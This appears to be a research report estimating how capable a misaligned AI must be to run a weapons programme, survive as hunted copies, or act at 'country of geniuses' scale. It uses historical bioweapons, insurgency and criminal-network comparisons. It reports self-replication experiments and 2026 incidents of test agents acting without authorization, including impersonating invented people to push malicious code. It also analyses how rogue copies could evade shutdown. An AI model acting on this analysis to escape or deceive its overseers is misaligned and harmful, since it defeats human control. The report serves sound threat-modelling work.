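The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and secretly expanded it after signing a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) compares it with Iraq's, drawing on visits to 16 Soviet facilities and interviews with more than a hundred of the scientists. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also interviewed former weapons scientists, and most of the costs in the table below come from her 2014 book.

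The fourth programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the sect should hasten the apocalypse. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes the team's findings on the sect's biological work.

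| Programme | People | Money | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak; about 485,000 in all by August 1945 | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices | About 3 years | One test and two bombs used in war |
| Soviet biological programme | About 65,000, at 40 to 50 sites | An estimated $35 billion | About 60 years, with a new programme from 1971 | A large arsenal of known agents; work on wholly new ones unfinished |
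| Iraqi biological programme | About 100 | More than $80 million in its last five years | About 20 years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme | About a dozen leaders, with helpers from a sect of up to 10,000 | About $10 million | About 6 years | Several attacks with no known human casualties |

Accounts differ somewhat on how much the Soviet scientists achieved. Smithson writes that Western scientists who visited the laboratories were appalled but also impressed by what their Soviet colleagues had done with basic equipment, and that altered versions of some known agents reached the arsenal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the work on engineered pathogens, the programme's main aim for two decades, never got beyond an exploratory stage. In both accounts, the most ambitious work was unfinished when the Soviet economy collapsed.

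The Soviet programme also had advantages not reflected in its staff or budget figures. It could house its scientists in unmapped closed cities. The KGB guarded the sites, spied on the staff and obtained materials abroad, and special courts handled any legal trouble. No senior scientist defected until 1989. An AI trying to secretly run a programme even a hundredth of that size would need another way to keep hundreds of people quiet.

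Both Iraq and Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Iraq killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the 1980s, and Aum's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen. Danzig says this is because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology requires "a hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The size of a programme is therefore a poor guide to its results unless the programmes being compared pursued the same kind of weapon.

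### Why large efforts fell short

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people have not written down and often could not, such as how to ride a bicycle. In a laboratory, it includes noticing that something looks wrong before any instrument shows it. People mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it, and they lose it if they stop practising.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of practical skill has held back biological weapons programmes more than a lack of materials or published science. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and can behave unpredictably, so written instructions leave out much of what matters. Skill with one organism may not carry over to another. Bleek gives the example of Aum, whose head of biological work had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria.

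In a large programme, much of the knowledge is spread across the team, and secrecy makes it harder to share. Soviet managers told new scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, and the programme had four levels of clearance. According to Smithson, few scientists knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that these restrictions harm covert programmes most, and affect small programmes as well as large ones.

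Bad management also damaged the programmes. By the mid-1980s, Iraq's programme hired more for loyalty to the ruling party than for technical skill, and officials approved projects whose science they may not have understood. The Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes all punished failure harshly, so staff sometimes reported false results. Aum carried out attacks without evidence that what it had made was dangerous. After repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

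The Manhattan Project was secret and compartmentalised too, but it succeeded. One difference is that nuclear materials behave much more predictably than living organisms. Another is that Oppenheimer persuaded the army to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work fairly freely. Secrecy alone doesn't make a programme fail, but it does more harm when the staff still have a lot to learn from one another.

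An AI might avoid some of these problems. It could give every instance access to all the project's records, and it would have no reason to choose its researchers for party loyalty. But instances can share only what someone has recorded, which leaves out much of a technician's skill.

### Thinking time and physical time

Suppose that a weapons programme takes ten years, and that for 30 percent of that time progress depends on thinking: reading, calculating, designing and deciding what to try next. For the other 70 percent, people are constructing buildings, running experiments or waiting for results. If T is the original length, s is the share of thinking and k is how many times faster the AI thinks, the new length is

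T × (1 − s + s/k)

With T = 10, s = 0.3 and k = 10, the programme takes 7.3 years. If thinking were instant, s/k would be zero and the programme would still take seven years. Making the AI a million times faster than a human instead of ten times faster therefore saves less than four months.

The Soviet atomic bomb project is the closest historical test of whether technical knowledge removes the need for a large industrial effort. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design, so Soviet scientists did not have to work everything out themselves. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the project still used about 600,000 people, more than the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The comparison is rough, because the war had devastated the country and the scientists had to check what the spies gave them, but having many of the answers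 did not remove the need for mines and factories.

AI could match the amount of work done at Los Alamos itself. Two thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for two and a half years would work 10 million hours, two and a half times the labour in RAND's most capable class of hacking operation. Ten thousand AI instances working around the clock at human speed could do that much in six weeks, if the work were all thinking and never had to wait for an experiment.

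The calculation above assumes that the physical work stays the same, but better thinking could also make some of it unnecessary. If r is the share of physical work that better planning avoids, then with instant thinking the programme takes

7 × (1 − r) years

Avoiding a quarter of the physical work leaves just over five years, and avoiding half leaves three and a half. To finish within one year, the planner would have to avoid 86 percent of the physical work.

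Past programmes wasted a lot of effort. The Soviet Union lost decades of progress in biology to Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with political backing who rejected genetics. The Manhattan Project spent about $1 billion on three plants that did the same job in different ways, partly because nobody knew which would work. It also had to keep replacing its workers, and at one site about 20 percent of the construction workforce left each month. A planner with perfect foresight could have saved much of this money, but would have saved less time, because the project built the plants in parallel and they ended up sharing the work.

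Some experiments are necessary, however, because nobody can predict their results, and a mistake in a long series of steps may not show until the end. An AI could choose experiments better and learn more from each one, which might avoid a quarter or even half of the physical work. To avoid 86 percent, it would have to predict most results without doing the experiments, and there is little evidence that any current model can do that in biology.

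Recent work on protein design gives some idea of how far prediction has come. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, some of which showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. According to UA.News, about 11 percent of the designs did so, which means a laboratory would have to make and test about nine designs for each one that worked. This is impressive research and must have saved many experiments, but it isn't evidence about weapons, which involve many more steps than making one molecule bind to another.

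### How Anthropic judges its models

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, used to refer to state programmes but is now defined by whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

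Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same verdict, "with some uncertainty". Much of the evidence came from specialists who tried to develop threat scenarios with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the rating for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

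The experts rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible. But they had guided the model themselves, so the ratings measure what an expert and a model can plan together. When Anthropic's science fellows tried something similar, their plans were only marginally feasible.

In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with relevant specialists did slightly better than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's verdict, because the threshold is about replacing specialists. However, there were only five teams, and the specialists noticed a problem that the model had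 missed.

Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the US biological design job market on a short automated test in that field. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to the weaknesses people found when working with the model. It rarely produced new ideas and sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies. It also tended to adopt whatever approach the user suggested and to offer optimistic plans until challenged.

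Iraq's weapons programme had a weakness similar to the model's tendency to agree with its users. A programme can spend years on the wrong project if its researchers, whether frightened scientists or an agreeable model, tell the leader what he wants to hear. Developers may be able to train this tendency out of a model faster than a dictatorship could have reformed itself. Users with expertise caught more of the model's errors, so the model is least reliable for users without expertise, who need it most. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's weaknesses may also have been worse in the version most of the human testers used, which had its safeguards removed.

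An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross the threshold but criticized how Anthropic had reached that judgement. It relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemistry. The reviewers estimated that the people in the automated test had between two and ten times the resources of the model, which might have done better with a larger budget. They found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the judgement before release.

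Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, the version for general use, has strong biology safeguards, and that organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. These restrictions do not show whether the model has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic also tightened its biology safeguards for Mythos 5 and 5.1, which it judged to be below it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers already make many of their decisions when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. It proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks.

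These assessments test thinking and planning. They compare the model with individual specialists over hours or days, while the historical programmes needed many kinds of specialist for years. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that no individual holds all the knowledge a programme needs, a model could replace any one specialist and still not replace the team. But the same model could also replace several specialists at once, and Anthropic's threshold would not distinguish that from replacing one.

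### Whether the old programmes are still a fair measure

The size of these programmes probably overstates what a weapon would require today. The Soviet Union was preparing for a world war and built enough capacity to supply one. Biologists now know far more than they did in the 1980s and have much better instruments. Small efforts have also done harm. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, working alone, although others have questioned the evidence.

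If the FBI was right, the same case also supports the view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, because one man with decades of practice and a working laboratory did what Aum could not with millions of dollars and many helpers. Bleek warns against generalizing from a sect as strange as Aum, whose failure he attributes as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more careful group might do better, but he also thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped Aum even if it had avoided its main mistake.

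New tools may not remove the need for skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, argues that even AI does not overcome this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (summarized in George Mason University, 2024). Models have improved a lot since then, and a good one can explain how to use a new tool, so her argument is stronger for manual work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also cautions that information alone may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials.

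The two views can be reconciled, because one is about how many people a programme needs and the other is about what those people must be able to do. Iraq's programme, with a hundred staff, and the Soviet Union's, with 65,000, struggled with the same kinds of problem, so a shortage of staff was probably not the cause. An estimate of how capable a dangerous AI must be is likely to be too high if it is based on the size of the Soviet programme, and too low if it is based only on scientific knowledge. Researchers could narrow this range by giving beginners a harmless laboratory task that normally takes months of training and measuring how much of that training a model's coaching could replace.

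For now, the most worrying human users are those who already have the practical skill. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. A state with trained staff and working laboratories could benefit even more, because the model would add ideas and planning to a programme that had everything else. A misaligned AI acting alone would start with the ideas and planning, but it would have to find skilled people, or robots good enough to replace them, and then keep the project hidden for however many years the physical work took.

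## Criminal networks and insurgencies that outlast pursuit

An AI that needed years to prepare an attack would have to keep running throughout those years. Suppose a misaligned AI has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control, and governments know about it and are trying to shut it down. The AI would have to keep finding computers, pay for them or use them without permission, and replace the copies that governments shut down.

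Insurgents, mafias and cybercriminal gangs face opponents with far more money and people, and they constantly lose members to arrest and death. Many survive anyway, a few for more than a century, so their record gives some idea of what a hunted AI would need to survive and how much it could achieve just by doing so.

### How long hunted groups last

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) examined 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended. Of the 268, 43 percent had reached a political settlement with their government. Local police and intelligence agencies had broken up another 40 percent, and military force had ended 7 percent. The remaining 10 percent, or about 27 groups, had won.

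Larger groups did much better. According to RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a summary of the same study, groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. The largest groups also lasted longer than the smallest. Success may partly explain size, since people are more willing to join a group that seems to be winning.

Insurgencies are usually larger than terrorist groups and try to control territory. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) examined 89 insurgencies and found a median length of ten years. The longer an insurgency lasted, the more likely the government was to win, although the relationship was weak. The study rejects the idea that insurgents win simply by outlasting the government.

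Outside help mattered more than time. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two-thirds of decided cases, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely won only one in five. Insurgencies rarely survived without sanctuary, and losing a sponsor often meant losing the sanctuary too. These are correlations, and some sponsors may have left because their side was already losing.

Criminal organizations mostly want money, so they can often survive without defeating anyone. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope estimated that Mexico's cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse, which is about a tenth of their membership every year. In the researchers' model, reducing recruitment weakened the cartels much more than extra arrests did. If the same is true of a hunted AI, governments would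 do better to cut off its supply of new computers than to chase individual copies.

### Guerrillas, a mafia and a ransomware gang

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) fought the Colombian government from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016. Its fighters sheltered in remote jungle and later across the Venezuelan border, and it paid for the war with cocaine, kidnapping and extortion. At its strongest, around 2000, it had close to 20,000 fighters, but it never took the capital. Connable and Libicki note that insurgents' military strength can backfire by alarming the government into fighting harder, as when Colombia renewed its campaign against a powerful FARC.

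The Taliban also had a refuge in Pakistan after they lost power in 2001. They regained power in 2021, when American troops left and the Afghan army collapsed. A refuge kept both groups going, but the outcome depended largely on whether the government each group was fighting held together.

The 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria in southern Italy, dates from the nineteenth century. Its clans are built around families, so a member who talks to the police usually has to betray his own relatives. Fewer members have done so than in the Sicilian mafia. When a boss goes to prison, a brother or cousin can replace him. Many residents keep quiet out of fear or because they depend on the clans for work. In 2023 an Italian court convicted more than 200 people in a single trial, but the 'Ndrangheta remains one of the main forces in Europe's cocaine trade.

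LockBit, a criminal group with no territory or family ties, rented out *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its customers, called "affiliates", carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds with LockBit. In February 2024 an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized LockBit's servers and took over its website, but the group had a new site within a week.

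The police did more lasting damage by publishing what they had learned about the affiliates and, in May, naming the alleged leader, a Russian named Dmitry Khoroshev. The agency said active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. LockBit could replace its servers in days, but criminals were reluctant to work with a gang whose records the police had read. Even so, Khoroshev stayed out of reach in Russia, and LockBit released a new version of its software in 2025.

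### A worm that survived and did little

Conficker was software, which makes it a closer match for an AI in one respect. It was a *worm*, a program that spreads between computers without human help, and it infected millions of Windows machines after appearing in November 2008. Security companies and researchers formed a working group and blocked most of the internet addresses through which its makers could send it instructions. The worm stayed on machines that nobody cleaned, and a decade later researchers were still finding it on hundreds of thousands of them.

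Conficker achieved very little in that time. In 2009 its makers briefly used some of the infected machines to send spam and sell fake antivirus software, but without instructions the worm could only keep spreading. An AI could make its own plans, so cutting it off from its makers would not neutralize it in the same way. But Conficker was a tiny program that ran on almost any office computer, often without the owner noticing. A capable AI model would make such a computer extremely slow, if it ran at all.

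### What an AI would use instead

An AI's refuge would be computers that its pursuers could not find or reach. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres, but it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that frontier models are small enough that a dangerous one could very probably run on a group of machines that no government monitors. A government might also shelter an AI, as Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs, but that government could then switch it off.

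The refuge could be inside an AI company, where a few unauthorized copies might go unnoticed among many legitimate ones. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has investigated such "rogue deployments", and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might have a motive to start one because training rewards agents for convincing people, by whatever means, that they have solved a problem.

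Computing would be the AI's main expense. A high-end graphics processor (GPU) that can run a mid-sized model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. Legitimate work or fraud might cover that, but regular payments to cloud companies leave traceable records. Unlike guerrillas, who can live off the land when money runs out, an AI stops at once if it loses its power supply.

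A network of AI copies could replace its members much more easily than a human network could. A new copy needs no training, has no family to threaten and can't go to prison. Most terrorist groups ended through police work or political settlements, which depend partly on people who fear prison, want to go home or will inform on their friends. A government could still offer an AI a deal, but neither side would have much reason to trust the other.

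Copies may still refuse to take part. In one experiment on self-replication, the open model Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 62 percent of its first 124 runs, and in 78 percent of 421 runs at a later stage. Copies are also a security risk for one another because, while an arrested guerrilla can stay silent, investigators who seized a working copy of an AI could test it to predict what the others would do.

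An AI might rely for local protection on people who found it useful, such as customers of a business it ran. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes strict identity checks by cloud, banking and online work companies, and publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. The identity checks would affect an AI more than the 'Ndrangheta, whose members have real names and neighbours who have known them since childhood.

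The AI might also be partly protected by the damage that a determined attempt to destroy it would do. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report by Michael Vermeer that explores disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Either would hurt far more people than most hunted AIs had hurt. The report also proposes a "hunter/killer" AI to find and delete the rogue one, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

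Even after a successful hunt, people might doubt that every copy of the AI was gone. Connable and Libicki found that some defeated insurgencies lay low and returned later, and that a war could be over for years before either side realized it. A hidden copy of an AI could similarly wait until people turned the affected networks back on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* concludes that replacing the computers and networks would give almost complete confidence that no copy remained, but says people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

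### Self-replication since 2024

In 2024, METR named this scenario *rogue replication*, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. METR was analyzing what future models might do, because models at the time could not complete all the steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that a year later models still had trouble passing identity checks, setting up copies that would keep running, and getting past realistic security.

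Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) then tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, telling a model to break into a server on a test network, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy working. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

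The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open Qwen model instead. In another test, a smaller Qwen model copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the test while the last copy was working and could have continued.

These tests left out most of what makes survival hard. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, the researchers told the model where to find the flaw, and nobody was trying to stop the copies. The servers also had suitable GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They also cite tests of replication skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which success rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent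 in 2025. No model in those tests tried to replicate spontaneously.

As models got better at replicating autonomously, companies stopped treating this ability as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for models that could do it, but reduced the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category of abilities that it researches but does not delay releases over. These changes would make sense if replication is dangerous only in combination with other abilities, but they also mean a model could become very good at surviving without crossing any of these thresholds.

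### Agents outside their test environments in 2026

In August 2026, AISI disclosed an incident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the agents was trying to evade pursuit, but the three cases give some evidence of how long unauthorized activity can last before anyone notices it.

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt one of its systems after an outage, which erased messages the agents had been leaving for one another. By 8 July they had set up a new message board. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days, or one every 25 seconds.

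Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. While trying to open an account to publish it, the model looked for a phone number and tried several times, without success, to get money to pay for one. It eventually opened an account without paying, but an AI that had to rent computers every month could not avoid paying so easily.

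AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. In the worst case, an agent posed online as several invented people to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

| Who ran the test | What the agents reached | When | How it came to light |
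|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, an application at the cloud company Modal, and one of OpenAI's own research clusters | 26 May to 19 July, with an interruption | A security alert about unusual activity |
| Anthropic, with the testing firm Irregular | Systems of three organizations | Six runs, the earliest in April | A review of old test records on 23 and 24 July |
| AISI | Public online services and people working on open-source software | 25 to 28 July | General security monitoring; AISI stopped it within about an hour of the alert |

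Agents also used what other agents had left behind. One agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Each agent lasted only as long as its test run, but later agents could still use what it left, much as a guerrilla army keeps its supply routes when fighters die.

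Experts disagree about how alarming this is. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because people had told the agents to hack and given them the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, thinks it is significant that agents from several developers took unauthorized routes even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

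The incidents are only weak evidence about survival under pursuit. The agents ran on computers that the testers controlled, so the testers could stop them by ending the runs. The testers also had records of what the agents had done, which people hunting an escaped AI would mostly lack. But some of the agents' activity went unnoticed for weeks or months, even though they had little reason to hide for long.

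### From surviving to growing

A hunted AI could survive for years as a few copies that never become a serious threat. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a model from ecology to work out when such a population would grow. Let N be the number of copies, which work together to obtain more computers, and let p(N) be the chance that a joint attempt succeeds. A success adds κ new copies for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the copies is lost during each attempt. If an attempt takes time τ, the population changes at the rate

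τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The population of AI copies grows only if p(N), the chance that an attempt by N copies succeeds, is greater than μ/κ. Suppose the AI loses 10 percent of its copies in each attempt (μ = 0.1) and a success adds one new copy for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5). The threshold is then 20 percent. If ten copies have a 10 percent chance of success, the population shrinks by about 5 percent per attempt on average. If a thousand cooperating copies have a 30 percent chance, it grows by about 5 percent per attempt and doubles in around 14 attempts.

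The individual copies are equally able in both cases. If they worked separately, growth would depend only on how good each copy was, not on how many there were. Crawley and Tanaka therefore warn that tests on a small group of agents cannot guarantee that a larger group would be safe. They call their theory a toy model and do not claim it gives realistic numbers for any particular AI.

The model assumes that the AI loses the same share of its copies whatever its size, and that it never runs short of computers to take over. Human groups suggest that the first assumption is too generous. LockBit attracted a huge police operation because it was the most active ransomware gang in the world. If a thousand copies drew enough attention to raise losses from 10 to 15 percent, they would lose exactly as many copies as they gained:

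0.5 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0

The AI would then survive without growing, as many criminal groups do. It might also choose to stay small, since a population that nobody notices loses fewer copies.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that even a few self-sustaining agents could have a considerable effect on society, and gives early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as precedents. This is plausible for crime and disruption. LockBit's attacks cost its victims a great deal, although it never had more than a few hundred affiliates. It is less plausible for control of a country. Few terrorist groups with under a thousand members won, even though many terrorist groups wanted much less than that.

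A small AI could still wait for a better opportunity, as the Taliban did. More computers will have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking. But the AI would also become obsolete while it waited. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models could solve the Zero Energy range, which the model it released in July had failed to solve. After two years in hiding, the AI would face defenders using much better models. It could try to keep up by running newer open models in place of its own copies, but those models might not share its goals.

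## The country of geniuses, and what speed and copying change

An AI that nobody was hunting could run far more copies than one in hiding, and some writers compare such an AI with the population of a whole country. No such country has ever existed to serve as a human precedent, so their benchmark multiplies what one very capable person can do by the number of copies and by how fast they work.

### Several hundred million copies

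A 2022 essay on how AI could defeat humanity based its headcount on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The essay measures both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Using figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, it assumes that a developer needs 10^30 FLOP to train the first AI with human-level ability, and that each copy then uses 10^14 FLOP per second:

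10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computing power would therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. According to the essay, this means AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and work out how to run more copies on each chip, until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.

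The headcount is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The calculation uses a running cost that is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's estimate instead, with nothing else changed, would cut the population to about 30 million. A reader pointed out that a developer who had spent nearly all its budget on training could not afford to run many copies. The essay's writer replied that someone would probably provide the same amount again once the model had proved so valuable.

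### Amodei's version

The best-known benchmark of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and works on its own for hours, days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of instances, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

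That essay is mostly about benefits. Amodei inferred that such an AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as people do, but he rejected the idea that it would transform the world within days.

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, used the same image as a warning. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They take ten cognitive actions for each one that anyone else takes. A national security adviser would have five worries:

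- The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world militarily.
- Terrorists might use some of its people as mercenaries.
- A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power.
- It might disrupt the world economy just by competing peacefully.
- It might change the world so quickly that societies become unstable.

Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so he sees the key question as whether it would. He considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the essay as an appeal to American policymakers and the AI industry to wake up.

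If the 50 million never slept, they would do as much work in a year as 2.2 billion people in full-time jobs:

50 million × 10 × 8,760 hours / 2,000 hours ≈ 2.2 billion

Few people would deny that a hostile population of this kind would be dangerous, but the example is too extreme to show how capable an AI must be to pose a danger. Fifty thousand geniuses might also be enough, or 50 million people of ordinary ability, as the 2022 essay suggests. A developer who treated the country of geniuses as the point where danger begins could miss a much smaller threat.

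### Counting instances from chips

Researchers can now estimate the number of instances from real hardware. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A group of chips serves many instances at once, because it can load the model's weights and use them for a whole batch of conversations. Each instance also needs its own working memory of what it has read and written, so instances on long tasks take up more of the hardware. If the chips produce R tokens per second in total and each instance needs r tokens per second, the number of instances is

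N = R / r

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how fast all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, and at that speed the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million instances at once. The low figure is for very long inputs, so it better fits agents that work on one task for days.

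At about three quarters of a word per token, 35 tokens per second is nearly 1,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as people talk. Amodei's 50 million people at ten times human speed are therefore within the range that existing chips could run, if we count only the text produced. But for long tasks, they would need three or four times as many of these chips as existed at the end of 2025. Many competing companies own the chips and use them to serve paying customers, and Epoch AI thinks demand is growing faster than supply. A misaligned AI therefore could not count on getting more than a small share of them.

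A more direct method is to measure how many agents the hardware can run. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays the recorded work of real coding agents to find how many a system can run at once without becoming too slow. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 chip can support 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. At that rate, ten thousand instances would need about 174 chips, and fifty million would need about 870,000. Wccftech also gives a figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, so fifty million would need about 814 megawatts, a little less than a large nuclear reactor supplies. A bigger model than the one tested would need more chips and power.

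Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If the number of instances also grew 4.6-fold a year, it would rise from 14 million to more than 50 million in about ten months.

The estimates count running copies, which are not the same as workers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Models can do many more tasks now, but if an operation includes a step that the model cannot do, a million copies will usually get stuck at the same step as one. Amodei argues that models are improving fairly evenly across all abilities, so the gaps may not matter in the end. That is a reasonable expectation for the long run, but the number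 of copies doesn't show which gaps remain.

### Work that cannot be hurried or split

The simple formula for hacking operations divides the whole workload by the number of instances and their speed. A better estimate separates three parts of the job:

T = D + S/V + P/(N × V)

Here T is the total time and V is the speed of each instance compared with a human. D is time spent waiting for the outside world, such as waiting for a target to install an update. S is sequential labour, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. P is labour that many instances can do in parallel.

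Suppose an operation takes 64,000 hours of human labour, as in the SolarWinds estimate, and that 2,000 of those hours are sequential. It also involves 1,000 hours of waiting. The split is invented. With a thousand instances at ten times human speed, the time is

1,000 + 2,000/10 + 62,000/(1,000 × 10) = 1,206 hours, or about 50 days

Simple division of the 64,000 hours gives 6.4 hours.

| Instances (N) | Speed (V) | Total time |
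|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3,310 hours (138 days) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,206 hours (50 days) |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,200 hours (50 days) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,021 hours (43 days) |
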